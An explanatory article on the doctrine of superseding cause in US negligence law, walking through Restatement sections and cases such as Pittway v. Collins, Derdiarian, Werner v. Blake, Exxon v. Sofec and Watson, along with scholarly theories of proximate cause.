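# Superseding cause in US tort law

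## What is a superseding cause, and how does a court decide whether there was one?

In US tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, a superseding cause is a later act or event that frees a careless person from liability for harm they helped cause. Suppose a builder leaves a trench open in a sidewalk, and a stranger later shoves a pedestrian into it. The pedestrian would not have been hurt without both the trench and the shove. If the shove is a superseding cause, the pedestrian can recover compensation only from the stranger. Otherwise, the shove is merely an intervening act, and the builder may have to pay as well.

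Superseding cause comes up mostly in negligence cases. The plaintiff, the person suing, must show that the defendant owed a legal duty to take reasonable care and breached it, that the plaintiff suffered harm, and that the breach is connected to the harm. Showing that connection takes two steps. Judge Raker (2009), in *Pittway Corporation v. Collins*, a decision of Maryland's highest court, described the first as finding out who or what caused the harm and the second as deciding who should pay for it. In the first step, factual cause, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Where several independent negligent acts combine, Maryland courts ask whether the conduct was a substantial factor in producing the harm. The second step is proximate cause, which includes superseding cause.

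A second step is needed because the chain of factual causes has no end. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a teaching text, gives the example of a driver who carelessly backs into a parked Porsche. The owner is a trauma surgeon, who reaches the hospital late, and a patient dies in the care of someone less skilled. The patient might have lived if the driver had not hit the car, but few people would expect the driver to be held liable for the death.

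### The Restatement's test

The usual starting point is a Restatement, a summary of judge-made law in numbered sections. Restatements are written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, whose members vote on drafts. They approved *Tentative Draft No. 4* (2025), a recent installment of the Third Restatement of Torts. A section becomes law in a state when that state's courts adopt it, not through legislation, and courts can adopt some sections without adopting others.

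The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Second, Torts*, whose negligence volume dates from 1965, has a separate group of sections on superseding cause. The Institute has since replaced parts of that work with the Third Restatement, which drops the word "superseding" but, according to Open Casebook, leads to much the same results. Maryland's courts were still applying the older sections in 2022.

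Section 441 defines an intervening force as one that actively operates in producing the harm after the defendant's negligent act or omission. Under section 440, a superseding cause is a third person's act or other force whose intervention prevents the defendant from being liable, even though the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. That definition names a legal result and gives no way of recognizing it. For that a court turns to section 442 and its six considerations:

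- (a) Whether the later force brought about a different kind of harm from the one the negligence threatened. A broken leg is what one expects from an open trench. Burns from a chemical that a passing truck leaked into it are something else.
- (b) Whether the later force or its consequences look extraordinary in hindsight, given the circumstances in which the force operated.
- (c) Whether the later force was independent of the situation the defendant created, or a normal result of it. A pedestrian who steps into the road to get around the trench is responding to it; a car that mounts the sidewalk because its brakes have failed is not.
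- (d) Whether the later force was due to a third person's act or failure to act.
- (e) Whether that person wronged the plaintiff, and so is liable to the plaintiff too.
- (f) How culpable the third person was.

The intervening person's culpability can decide a case by itself. *Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) compares two decisions from the 1880s. In Illinois, a municipality that had left a dangerous drop remained liable when someone carelessly forced the plaintiff over it. In Indiana, a town escaped liability because someone had pushed the plaintiff on purpose.

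Section 442 assigns no weights to its considerations, and judges can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. In *Dew v. Crown Derrick Erectors, Inc.* (2006), the Texas Supreme Court split over whether a later act was superseding or merely intervening, and Justice Brister called the factors "broad and rather amorphous."

Section 447 gives firmer guidance for the commonest situation, in which the later act is itself negligent. The later negligence does not supersede if any one of three things is true: the defendant should have realized that someone might act that way; a reasonable person who knew the situation at the time of the later act would not find it highly extraordinary; or the act was a normal consequence of the situation the defendant created, and the manner of doing it was not extraordinarily negligent. So one careless person rarely escapes by pointing to ordinary carelessness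 in another. (Sections 448 and 449 have separate rules for crimes.)

Section 435(2) also allows a court to find no proximate cause if, looking back from the harm to the negligence, it seems "highly extraordinary" that the negligence led to the harm. This standard gives courts wide discretion. Raker recounts a 1991 Maryland case in which a badly parked tractor-trailer blocked the view of two drivers, who then collided. The court thought the drivers' carelessness was foreseeable, so the parked truck remained a proximate cause. Three years later, the same court considered a motel employee who had left a van unattended with the keys in it. An escaped psychiatric patient stole the van and hit a car. The court held that the theft was highly predictable but that the way the thief drove was "highly extraordinary." Another court might well have expected the thief to drive badly.

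### The facts of Pittway v. Collins

In 1989 the Ryland Group built and sold a house in Gaithersburg, Maryland. A subsidiary of Pittway Corporation had made its smoke detector, which ran on household current and had no backup battery. The buyers finished the basement without a permit and later rented the house to the Chapman family, whose sons slept in windowless rooms in the basement. On the night of June 13, 1998, thunderstorms knocked out the power. The boys and two guests lit about six candles to keep playing Monopoly. The eldest, who was seventeen, put out all but one and went to bed at around 4:45 a.m. About fifteen minutes later, the last candle started a fire. The detector did not sound because the power was out. The guests, Stephon Collins Jr. and Samuel Juster, aged thirteen and twelve, died, and one of the Chapman boys lost both legs.

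The families sued the detector's manufacturers and Ryland, among others. The manufacturers and Ryland asked the trial judge to dismiss the case at the outset. For that motion, they did not contest factual cause, but argued that the landlords' and tenants' later carelessness had superseded their own. The trial judge agreed. An intermediate court reversed, and Maryland's highest court agreed with the intermediate court.

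Raker did not go through the six considerations one by one, but the facts fit easily under them. The harm was exactly the kind to expect when a smoke detector stays silent, which counts against a superseding cause. The candle was not extraordinary either, since people light candles when the power fails, which is when this detector stopped working. The unpermitted basement, the lack of an emergency exit and the unattended flame count in favor of a superseding cause, because other people were responsible for them and the missing battery had not prompted the basement work. The plaintiffs answered the point about the candle by alleging that Ryland never passed on the user's manual, which warned that the detector would not work in an outage, and that the Chapmans would have taken the candles away if they had known. On culpability, the complaint described much carelessness but no malice.

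The court found two readings of the facts permissible. The first was that the deaths were the ordinary result of a defective detector, since candles start fires, people sleep in basements with poor exits, and they die if nothing wakes them. The second was that the deaths came from a "perfect storm" that had developed over nearly ten years and was too remote from the manufacturer's choice of power supply.

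Pittway and Ryland argued that the court should consider only whether the intervening acts, such as the illegal conversion of the basement, were foreseeable, and not whether death by fire was. The court held that both matter. The holding is important because almost any chain of events looks unlikely when each link is described in enough detail.

The court found two readings but could not choose between them on a motion to dismiss, when a judge looks only at the complaint, takes its factual allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favor. The judge could not yet know what the user's manual warned of or how much time a working alarm would have given the boys to escape, and both facts bore directly on the question. The court had found no American case about similar detectors in which a complicated defense of this sort had succeeded on a motion to dismiss. It left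 open the possibility that a judge could find a superseding cause at summary judgment, the later stage at which a judge can decide a case on the evidence without a trial.

### Judge and jury

The jury ordinarily decides proximate cause. A judge may decide it as a matter of law only when the facts allow a single reasonable inference. Pennsylvania's rule is similar. Under *Vattimo v. Lower Bucks Hospital, Inc.*, the jury decides whether conduct was a substantial cause if reasonable jurors could differ. The motel's van case ended at summary judgment because the Maryland court concluded that reasonable jurors could not differ.

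Judges also decide whether to instruct a jury on superseding cause. In *Meghan Handy, et al. v. Box Hill Surgery Center LLC, et al.* (2022), in an opinion by Chief Judge Wells, a Maryland appeals court reviewed a trial over a contaminated steroid. A doctor had bought the drug from a compounding pharmacy, a business that mixes medicines, and injected it into Brenda Rozek, who died of fungal meningitis. Rozek's family argued that there was no intervening force because the pharmacy had done nothing after the injection. But their own expert had testified that the doctor was already negligent in ordering the drug, and the pharmacy had failed to sterilize the vials while filling that order. The court held that this was enough evidence to justify an instruction. Plaintiffs who allege several breaches may therefore give the defense an earlier breach, after which another party's conduct can count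 as intervening.

The instruction was far simpler than section 442. The judge told jurors, in substance, that a reasonably foreseeable later event does not excuse the defendant, but one so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it does. The jury still sent out a note asking whether a superseding cause had to come after the defendant's act, and the judge referred them back to the instruction. The jury found that the doctor had been negligent and that this negligence had caused Rozek's death, but that the pharmacy's negligence was a superseding cause, so the doctor was not liable.

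### Is it really about causation?

That verdict sounds odd because the jury found that the doctor caused the death but was not its legal cause. Scholars have long disputed whether the second finding is about causation at all. Formalists such as Joseph Beale of Harvard treated proximate cause as a fact about the world, which a court discovers and then uses as a reason for imposing liability. The legal realists, who believed that judges decide mainly by their sense of justice and social policy, thought the reasoning ran in the opposite order. Leon Green argued that a judge who seems to be asking about cause is asking whether the defendant should be held responsible, and then states the answer in causal language. The treatise writers William Prosser and W. Page Keeton suggested that "responsible cause" would be a better name for proximate cause.

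The Restatement partly supports the realists. Two of its considerations, wrongfulness (e) and culpability (f), have no effect on physical processes such as the spread of a fire. And according to an official comment on section 435(2), the question is, strictly, whether the defendant's duty was meant to guard against the particular hazard, though courts often treat it as one of causation.

Knobe and Shapiro accept that moral judgment plays a part but think the realists are wrong about when. On their account, people first judge whether an act broke a norm. That judgment affects which of the many contributing factors they regard as *the* cause, and they decide who should be liable only after that. Knobe and Shapiro also point out that some states give close relatives immunity from each other's negligence suits, so a drunk driver who runs over a spouse may owe nothing. No judge would conclude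 from this that the driving was not a proximate cause of the injury, as one might expect if "proximate cause" simply meant "should pay."

Their main evidence comes from psychology experiments. In one, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, which leaves none for an important message. Only the assistant was allowed to take pens, and participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. A realist could attribute this to a wish to blame the professor. But a second experiment found a similar effect when the outcome wasn't bad, so there was nothing to blame anyone for. Sue buys the left bookend of a pair, and Bill gets the right one. Participants rated Sue as less of a cause of the couple owning both when Bill had stolen his bookend than when he had bought it.

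A model by Thomas Icard and colleagues accounts for the pattern. Let *c* be the probability, between 0 and 1, that people thinking about a case imagine the defendant's act happening, and *a* the same for the later act. Normal acts get high values and norm violations low ones. The causal strength of the defendant's act is then

(1 − *c*) × necessity + *c* × sufficiency.

Where the harm requires both acts, the defendant's act is fully necessary, so its necessity is 1. It is sufficient only to the extent that people imagine the other act happening as well, so its sufficiency is *a*. The defendant's score is therefore 1 − *c* + *ca* and the later actor's is 1 − *a* + *ca*, which means the more abnormal act scores higher and supersedes the other. If *c* and *a* are both 0.5, each actor scores 0.75. If the later act is so outrageous that *a* falls to 0.1, the defendant's score drops to 0.55 and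 the later actor's rises to 0.95.

Unlike a theory based on blame, the model also predicts that breaking a rule should make someone *less* of a cause when either act alone would have been enough. In such cases necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so an act's score is *c*. Experimenters tested this with a case in which two employees walk into a room and set off a motion detector that one person could have triggered. Participants rated one of them as less of a cause when he had disobeyed an order to stay away. Other psychologists still attribute the broader effect of norms to a desire to blame, but this result is hard for them to explain.

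To extend their model from experimental participants to judges, Knobe and Shapiro go through the cases in Prosser and Keeton's treatise. Much of the law fits the model, since ordinary negligence seldom supersedes earlier negligence, while gross or deliberate wrongdoing often does. But courts have held a hotel liable when a burglar took jewelry from a safe the hotel had carelessly left unlocked, although burglary is worse than forgetting a lock. For such cases they propose an exception for duties whose purpose is to guard against wrongdoing, which no experiment had tested when they wrote. The model also doesn't explain why a railroad was not liable to a brakeman who fell while repairing a defective coupling. They explain that result by policy, which concedes part of the realists' case. Because they had to judge for themselves which of two acts was more abnormal in each case, the fit with the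 case law is weaker evidence than the experiments.

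## Which later accidents cut off liability, and does dividing fault make the rule unnecessary?

Ordinary carelessness seldom supersedes earlier carelessness. New York's highest court set the boundary in two decisions two years apart. The later one, Chief Judge Cooke's 1980 opinion in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp.*, concerned a driver who lost consciousness and drove into a street excavation.

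### The car and the kettle

In the fall of 1973, Felix Contracting was laying a gas main under Oak Street in Mount Vernon, New York, for the utility Con Edison. The hole took up most of the eastbound lane. Harold Derdiarian, who worked for a subcontractor, had come to seal the main with liquid enamel heated to 400 degrees. He asked to park his truck east of the hole to keep the kettle of enamel away from oncoming traffic. Felix's foreman told him to leave the truck on the west side, and he set the kettle down there, near the curb. Felix had put up a single wooden sawhorse barricade on that side.

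On November 21, James Dickens was driving east when he had a seizure and passed out. He was under treatment for epilepsy and had neglected to take his medication on time. His car broke through the barricade and hit both Derdiarian and the kettle. The impact threw Derdiarian into the air, and the enamel splashed over his face, head and body and set him on fire, but he survived.

At trial, Lawrence Lawton, an expert in traffic safety, testified that contractors usually protect workers by placing a barrier, such as a truck, a piece of heavy equipment or a pile of dirt, across the whole width of an excavation to keep cars out. He added that Felix should have had two flagmen instead of one, and signs warning drivers of the single lane ahead. The jury assigned 55% of the liability to Felix, 35% to Dickens and 10% to Con Edison.

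Felix appealed, arguing that this was a freakish accident for which Dickens alone was to blame. One judge on the intermediate court, Cohalan, agreed. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting Corp*, Cohalan wrote that the accident was no more to be expected than a helicopter crashing onto the kettle. Cohalan listed fourteen events that Felix would have had to foresee, including the temperature of the enamel and the place where Dickens blacked out.

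Cooke thought that Felix needed to foresee much less. A main danger of leaving a work site unguarded is that a driver will carelessly enter it and injure a worker, and that is what happened. It did not matter why the driver lost control, or whether the car hit the worker or hit something that then hurt him. Cooke held that a later act cannot supersede when the chance of its occurring is "the very same risk which renders the actor negligent."

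The missing precaution explains why the general risk has to be foreseeable but the manner of the accident does not. A solid barrier stops a car whether the driver is drunk, asleep or having a seizure, so a contractor deciding whether to build one doesn't need to predict which it will be. But if nobody could have expected cars to enter the site, Felix would have had no reason to build the barrier and would not have been negligent in leaving it out.

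Courts that require the details of an accident to be foreseeable can reach strange results. *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility* (Wright 2003) describes a Mississippi case in which a company delivering gasoline carelessly started a fire that threatened to blow up a filling station. A woman across the street ran to pick up her two-year-old son, fell over a chair and later miscarried. The state's supreme court ruled for the company, reasoning that the company could hardly have foreseen a chair that she herself had not noticed.

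### Negligence that only puts someone at the scene

In 1978, the New York court freed a car rental company from liability. Lake's case summary, *Ventricelli v. Kinney System Rent A Car, Inc*, recounts that Kinney rented out a car with a trunk lid that would not close properly, then tried and failed to repair it. While Ventricelli was parked and trying to shut the lid, the driver of the car behind accidentally accelerated into him. A jury found Kinney liable, but the appellate courts dismissed the claim.

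The majority accepted, in a passage that Cohalan quotes, that Kinney should have expected its customer to keep trying to close the lid, but not that it should have expected the collision. Ventricelli was standing in a parking space, not a lane of traffic, and might well have been there anyway to load or unload the trunk. In *Derdiarian*, Cooke explained that Kinney's negligence had merely provided the occasion for an unrelated act, and that the injuries differed in kind from those one would expect from a broken trunk. The parking space seems important, because if the lid had flown up on a highway and forced Ventricelli to stop in traffic, a rear-end collision would look much more like one of the dangers of renting out such a car.

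New York still uses this distinction. In *Campbell v Central N.Y. Regional Transp. Auth* (2006), the New York Court of Appeals cited both cases and dismissed an injury claim because a third party had supplied an ill-fitting replacement wheelchair. The court held that this act had operated on the transit authority's original negligence but had not flowed from it.

Texas has a similar line of cases, which its supreme court extended to much harder facts in *Werner Enterprises, Inc. v. Blake* (2025). Chief Justice Blacklock wrote for five justices, and three dissented in part. On December 30, 2014, Trey Salinas was driving a pickup east on Interstate 20 near Odessa, with Jennifer Blake and her three children as passengers. Freezing rain had coated the road. Salinas lost control, crossed a 42-foot grass median in about two seconds and collided with a westbound Werner truck. The crash killed a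 seven-year-old, left a twelve-year-old quadriplegic and gave Blake and her other son brain injuries.

The truck's driver, a trainee named Shiraz Ali, was going about 50 miles per hour when he braked. That was below the speed limit, but first responders thought the fastest safe speed was 10 to 15. The jury put 70% of the responsibility on other Werner employees, 14% on Ali and 16% on Salinas, and awarded the family about $89.7 million.

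Blacklock assumed that Ali was negligent and that the collision would not have happened without his negligence, but still ruled for him and Werner. Texas also requires the negligence to be a substantial factor in the harm, and in Blacklock's view Ali's speed had merely put him in the pickup's path, a "happenstance of place and time." Blacklock pointed out that the pickup would also have missed Ali if he had been driving at 100 miles per hour. Salinas's loss of control was the sole proximate cause. The claims against Werner for training Ali badly and sending him out in the storm also failed, because they required Ali's driving to be a proximate cause.

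The comparison with 100 miles per hour is the weakest part of the opinion. It accounts only for speed's effect on where a truck is at a given moment, but speed also determines how soon the truck can stop and how hard it hits, as Justice Bland argued in the partial dissent in *Werner Enterprises, Inc. v. Blake*. Werner's own expert had testified that a truck going 15 miles per hour would have stopped before the crash. On the same highway that day, another car had crossed the median and hit a truck going about 5 miles per hour, and its driver was unhurt. Werner also trained its drivers to slow to a crawl on ice because *other* vehicles are likely to lose control.

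Bland contrasted this with an earlier Texas case much closer to *Ventricelli*. A highway worker towing a flashing arrow sign pulled over, allegedly because the sign had malfunctioned, and a driver who had fallen asleep crashed into the sign and killed him. The sign's defect explained why the worker was at the roadside but had no effect on the force of the crash. Bland also considered what would have happened if Ali had been the one badly hurt and had sued Salinas, who would surely have been entitled to have the jury consider Ali's speed.

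Even so, Bland agreed that the verdict could not stand, because no reasonable juror could hold Ali more responsible than Salinas. Bland would have ordered a new trial. Blacklock's ruling is also narrower than it sounds. It concerns only the driving errors of two motorists, and Blacklock did not rule out claims that a vehicle defect or an unworn seat belt had made injuries worse.

### The Third Restatement's single test

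The Third Restatement's 2010 volume on physical and emotional harm applies one rule, the risk standard, to all these cases. Section 29 limits defendants' liability to harms that result from the risks that made their conduct tortious (wrongful under tort law). Section 34 sets the same limit for cases in which something else, such as a storm or another person's independent act, also helped to cause the harm.

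To apply the standard, a court first asks why the conduct was negligent. Felix's barricade was inadequate because cars might get past it and injure workers, either directly or by hitting equipment. Derdiarian's burns resulted from that risk, so Felix is liable under section 29, and considering Dickens's driving under section 34 does not change the result. Renting out a car with a bad trunk lid is negligent because the lid might fly up and block the driver's view, or fall on someone. Being hit by another car in a parking space does not result from either risk, so Kinney is not liable.

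Since section 34 repeats section 29, a court that has identified the risks and decided whether the harm resulted from them has already dealt with the later act. It doesn't need to weigh the separate list of factors in section 442 or decide whether anything "broke" a chain of causes. A bizarre later event matters only as a sign that the harm may have come from a different risk.

The standard still requires judgment. If one describes Kinney's risk as "injury to a customer who has to stop and deal with the lid," the collision falls within it. *Werner* would likewise depend on whether the danger of driving fast on ice includes hitting other people's skidding cars too hard. The evidence about truckers' training suggests that it does, or at least that a jury could think so.

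Iowa's supreme court adopted the standard in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), a case described in Sloven's *Who Could Have Seen This Coming* (2015). James Kaczinski and Michelle Lockwood had partly taken apart a trampoline and left it in their yard for a week or two. A thunderstorm blew the top more than 38 feet onto a rural road, where Charles Thompson swerved to avoid it and rolled his car into a ditch. The trial judge dismissed the case without a trial, reasoning that nobody could have foreseen that the wind would move the trampoline, so the couple owed Thompson no duty and had not legally caused his injuries. The intermediate appeals court agreed.

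The Iowa Supreme Court disagreed on both points. It took foreseeability out of the question of duty, which a judge decides, and replaced "proximate cause" and the substantial factor test with scope of liability, which the factfinder usually decides. The jury therefore had to decide whether a loose trampoline top near a road creates a risk of this kind of crash. The storm needed no special treatment, because wind can hardly excuse the people who left the top untied if the danger of doing so is that wind will carry it into traffic.

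Wright thinks it is a mistake to rely on the risk standard alone. On this account, the courts' decisions fit three separate limits better than a test of whether the harm matches the risk. A defendant escapes liability if the harm would have happened anyway without any wrongful conduct, if there was a superseding cause, or if the harm did not occur as one of the foreseeable risks played out. (The last limit, which Wright calls "risk playout," also ends liability once the hazards from that risk have died away.)

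Wright keeps superseding cause separate from a risk test because superseding cause concerns the later event, while a risk test concerns the harm. To supersede, the later event must have been both necessary for the injury and highly unexpected. How a court should judge unexpectedness depends on the kind of event. If someone was trying to reduce the danger, as a rescuer does, the court should go through the events one at a time with hindsight and ask whether each was extraordinary given what had already happened, which makes it hard for the defendant to avoid liability. There is less reason to use a test so favorable to the plaintiff for acts that exploit the danger or have nothing to do with it.

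*Lynch v. Fisher*, a Louisiana case from 1947, shows how far the step-by-step method can extend liability. A truck driver parked on a road at night without lights, and a car crashed into the truck and caught fire. A bystander helped pull out the couple inside. He found a pistol on the floor of the car and handed it to the husband, who was delirious from the crash and shot him. Preventing shootings is not a usual reason for putting lights on a parked truck, and the court admitted that no truck driver could have contemplated this one. But it found no break between one step and the next and allowed the rescuer's claim.

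A supporter of section 34 could reply that injury to rescuers is among the risks of causing a crash, and that the pistol was only the manner in which it happened. The answer then depends largely on how broadly one describes the risk. But the step-by-step method also has a problem, which the treatise writer John Fleming illustrated with an Australian case. Bad work on a wheel bearing might make a wheel come off, the bare axle might strike sparks, and the sparks might light dry grass and burn down a building twelve kilometers away. Each step makes the next foreseeable, but it is hard to argue that a careless mechanic should have foreseen the building burning down.

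### Does comparative fault replace the doctrine?

Some courts and scholars would also drop superseding cause because juries now divide fault into percentages. Under the old common law, a plaintiff who was even slightly negligent recovered nothing, and a slightly negligent defendant might have to pay for the whole loss. Superseding cause gave courts a way around both rules. These courts and scholars argue that the doctrine is unnecessary once each party bears the loss in proportion to its fault.

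In *Barry v. Quality Steel Products, Inc*, Justice Norcott (2003) accepted this argument for Connecticut. Neil Barry and Bernard Cohade were shingling a roof when their platform collapsed. The platform had rested on metal brackets made by Quality Steel, and the arm of the bracket found on the ground was about 10 to 12% thinner than the company's specifications required. The defendants blamed DeLuca, the carpenters' employer, for providing no other protection against falls, and a co-worker who may have used nails that were too small. The jury found that the bracket was defective and that the defect was a proximate cause of the fall, but also that the conduct of DeLuca and its employees superseded the defect, so the manufacturer and seller owed nothing. Workers' compensation law barred a damages suit against DeLuca, so the carpenters had nobody left to sue.

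The court ordered a new trial without any instruction on superseding cause. Norcott thought it inconsistent to make negligent parties pay in proportion to their fault but let one of them pay nothing because someone else was negligent later. He also thought the doctrine put too much weight on the order of events, when most accidents come from several conditions converging, and that it repeated a question jurors had already answered. On the last point he drew on Michael Green, a law professor who helped write the Third Restatement and who argued that the risk standard already serves the doctrine's purpose.

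In Indiana, Justice Boehm was more cautious in *Control Techniques, Inc. v. Johnson* (2002). John Johnson was seriously burned while measuring the voltage of a circuit breaker at a steel plant. A jury put his loss at $2 million and assigned 80% of the fault to the company that had installed the breaker, 15% to Johnson and 5% to Control Techniques, which had designed and built it. Control Techniques, liable for $100,000, objected that the judge had refused to instruct the jury on superseding cause.

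Boehm held that the state's comparative fault statute had left the doctrine intact, but that a separate instruction was unnecessary. Calling the installation a superseding cause means only that Control Techniques did not proximately cause the injury and that its share of fault is zero. Justice Dickson dissented, and had a point. The jurors had heard only that a proximate cause is one without which the injury would not have occurred, and which leads to it in "a natural and continuous sequence." If the whole doctrine comes down to foreseeability, the jury instructions should have mentioned it.

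Suppose that fault is divided by the percentages in *Derdiarian*, the loss is $1 million, each party owes only its own share, and Dickens can pay no more than $100,000. A finding that his driving superseded the negligence at the site would free both Felix and Con Edison from liability, so the plaintiff could collect at most $100,000.

| Finding | Felix owes | Con Edison owes | Dickens owes | Derdiarian collects |
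|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving does not supersede | $550,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 | $750,000 |
| Driving supersedes | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

(Felix had also agreed by contract to cover Con Edison's liability, so in the first row it would end up owing $650,000.)

A jury that thought Felix was barely at fault could lower the company's share to 5%, but Felix would still owe $50,000. Only a finding of no proximate cause brings the share to zero. A reduced share seems fair for Felix, which created the danger that hurt Derdiarian. It would be harder to justify charging Kinney even 5% for a collision that had nothing to do with the danger of a broken trunk lid. Dividing fault determines how much each responsible party should pay, but a court still needs some way to decide which parties are responsible.

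The federal courts take this view in admiralty, the law of ships and navigation. The tanker *Exxon Houston* broke away from a mooring that Sofec had made and ran aground several hours later. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Exxon Co. v. Sofec, Inc.*, the trial judge found that Exxon's own negligence had superseded the mooring's failure and was the sole proximate cause of the grounding. Shirley Hufstedler, Exxon's lawyer, argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the captain's bad navigation should not completely absolve the other companies, because admiralty law had adopted comparative fault in 1975.

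In *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the requirement of proximate cause and the doctrine of superseding cause still apply under comparative fault. The Court saw no inconsistency in dividing damages only among parties whose negligence was a proximate cause. The doctrine does not always favor the earlier wrongdoer. In *City of Boston v. Maritrans* (1999), a federal appeals court used *Sofec*'s definition of superseding cause but rejected the defendants' claim that the city's failure to maintain a fendering system met it, finding that this failure was a second proximate cause alongside the defendants' own negligence.

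*Sofec* is sound on proximate cause but less convincing on a plaintiff's own negligence. Exxon recovered nothing for the grounding, just as it would have under the old rule that barred negligent plaintiffs from recovering. In *Torres v. El Paso Electric Co.* (1999), which Norcott discusses, a man replacing a roof had touched a power line, and the electric company blamed him, his employer and several contractors. New Mexico's supreme court rejected the superseding cause instruction, partly because jurors might use it to revive the old rule without meaning to. That danger was smaller in Exxon's case, which a judge decided without a jury.

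*Barry* and *Sofec* differ less than they seem to. Norcott still requires proximate cause before anyone pays a share, so a Connecticut court could dismiss a claim like Ventricelli's. But a Connecticut jury can no longer find that a defect was a proximate cause and then excuse the manufacturer because someone else was careless afterwards. Norcott limited the decision to later negligence and left crimes, intentional torts and forces of nature for other cases. *Werner* shows that the outcome may depend little on whether a court uses the label "superseding cause". Texas has a statute for dividing responsibility, and Blacklock's opinion did not rest on a finding of superseding cause, yet the ruling eliminated 84% of the jury's allocation.

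## When does another person's crime end the first wrongdoer's liability?

Courts seldom excuse a wrongdoer because someone else was later careless, but they have been much more willing to do so when the later act is a crime. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & R.R. Co.* (Court of Appeals of Kentucky, 1910), a railroad's liability for an explosion depended on whether a man had struck a match carelessly or to cause the explosion.

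### The match on Madison Street

On the evening of June 14, 1907, the railroad was hauling a tank car of gasoline through a populous part of Louisville. The car derailed at about 7:30, and its discharge pipe and valve broke. Gasoline ran down a gutter for several hours, and its vapor spread 500 or 600 feet. At about 11:30, Charles Duerr struck a match on Madison Street, a block from the wreck. The explosion threw John Watson from his bed and almost demolished his house, leaving him unconscious in the ruins with a broken jaw and one cheek nearly torn from his face.

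Watson sued for $20,000. His witnesses blamed the derailment on a loose rail joint over rotten ties, and said the crew had made the leak worse by opening a manhole on top of the tank and the valve underneath. Neighbors testified that nobody had warned them, and one had kept lights burning in her house until the explosion. The railroad's witnesses said the track was reasonably safe, the crew had done everything possible to stop the leak, and guards had kept spectators and lights away.

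Duerr admitted striking the match. He testified that he had just come back from a park with a friend and two young women, knew nothing of the derailment, and was lighting a cigar. The friend and one of the women supported his account. But a man across the street, who had a clear view under an electric light, testified that he saw no cigar or pipe and that Duerr struck the match on a fence and threw it into the visible vapor. The railroad had fired Duerr, a telegraph operator, that morning. Two men testified that twenty minutes before the explosion they had heard him tell his companion, "Let us go and set the damn thing on fire." A grand jury later indicted him for burning a stable that the explosion had destroyed. He pleaded guilty to a lesser offense and received a $350 fine.

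The trial judge concluded that Duerr had acted on purpose and told the jury to find for the railroad. Judge Settle, writing for the appeals court, ordered a new trial. Settle reasoned that if the railroad's negligence had filled the street with gas, someone would very probably strike a match there, so the railroad would not be excused if Duerr had lit his match carelessly or unwittingly. It would be excused if he had acted maliciously, because it could not have foreseen that anyone would set off the gas deliberately. Since there was evidence for both accounts, the jury had to decide between them.

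The railroad asked for a rehearing, and in June 1910 the court changed one point in the railroad's favor. The original opinion had let jurors consider the alleged threat only in deciding whether to believe Duerr. The court now let them treat it as evidence of his motive. The indictment and guilty plea, which came after the explosion, could still be used only to judge his credibility. The change mattered because disbelieving Duerr's story about the cigar would not prove that he meant to cause an explosion, while the threat was some evidence that he did.

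### Is anyone bound to anticipate crime?

Settle's distinction rested partly on a general rule that a defendant "is not bound to anticipate the criminal acts of others." That plausibly describes the railroad's position, since nobody replaces rotten ties to prevent arson. But the rule is much too broad to apply in every case. Locks and night guards exist mainly to stop crime, and if a crime always excused the person who neglected such a precaution, the duty to take it would not help the victim.

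The Supreme Court of Kentucky later abandoned the rule in *Britton v. Wooten* (1991), which concerned a fire that destroyed a grocery store in Louisa. According to LexPlug's brief of the case, employees had stacked flammable trash against the building as high as the eaves, in breach of fire regulations. The court held that arson is not a superseding cause if the defendant's negligence created a foreseeable risk of it. In *Howard v. Spradlin*, according to another LexPlug brief, an unknown arsonist set fire to a truck that the defendant had parked where parking was permitted. The court in that case found no negligence and distinguished the truck from trash piled beside a building.

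A better defense of the result in *Watson* does not depend on foresight. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that both law and ordinary speech do not trace the cause of a harm back past a free, deliberate and informed act. Suppose a smoker drops a lit cigarette at the edge of a forest. The smoker caused the forest fire if a breeze spreads the flames, but if the flames are dying and a stranger pours gasoline on them, the stranger caused it. An act done under threat, in an emergency or in ignorance of the facts does not have the same effect. This explains why Duerr's state of mind mattered. He chose to cause an explosion if he threw a match into the vapor to set it off, but not if he lit a cigar without knowing about the gas.

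*Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams 2023) defends the related view that a court should trace an injury's causes backward and stop when it reaches causes that can "absorb" responsibility for the harm, unless there is a reason to continue. On this view, if Duerr acted maliciously, the inquiry would ordinarily end with him.

Both accounts have difficulty with a defendant who leaves a door unlocked, allowing a burglar to get in. The burglar acts freely, deliberately and with full knowledge, yet locking the door was meant to prevent burglary. Hart and Honoré dealt with this by recognizing a separate ground of liability for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm. That seems right, but it means a court cannot decide the case just by finding a deliberate act and must also decide what the defendant's precaution was supposed to prevent.

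### The Restatement's question about risk

Under section 442B of the Second Restatement, a defendant whose negligence creates or increases the risk of a particular harm, and is a substantial factor in causing it, remains liable even if another force brings about the harm. The exception is harm that a third person causes intentionally and that is outside the scope of the risk the defendant created.

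Sections 448 and 449 help to identify that risk. Under section 448, a third person's intentional tort or crime is a superseding cause even if the defendant's negligence created the opportunity for it, unless the defendant realized or should have realized that such an opportunity might arise and that someone might take it. Under section 449, a third person's act, even a crime, does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of such an act is "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent."

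These sections keep part of the older premise, because a deliberate crime is still a superseding cause unless the plaintiff can point to a reason why it should not be. In the official illustrations to section 442B, carelessly bumping someone into an open sidewalk trench is not a superseding cause, but deliberately pushing someone in is. The risk of an assault is not what makes it careless to leave the trench open.

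In *Brenda Snell v. Norwalk Yellow Cab, Inc., et al* (2019), Justice Palmer of the Connecticut Supreme Court gave a similar example. A landlord had left broken concrete in a yard where children played, and a child dropped a piece from a third-floor landing onto a smaller child's head. The landlord could be liable, because children throw things. If an adult had deliberately dropped the same piece, Palmer thought the landlord would win without a trial.

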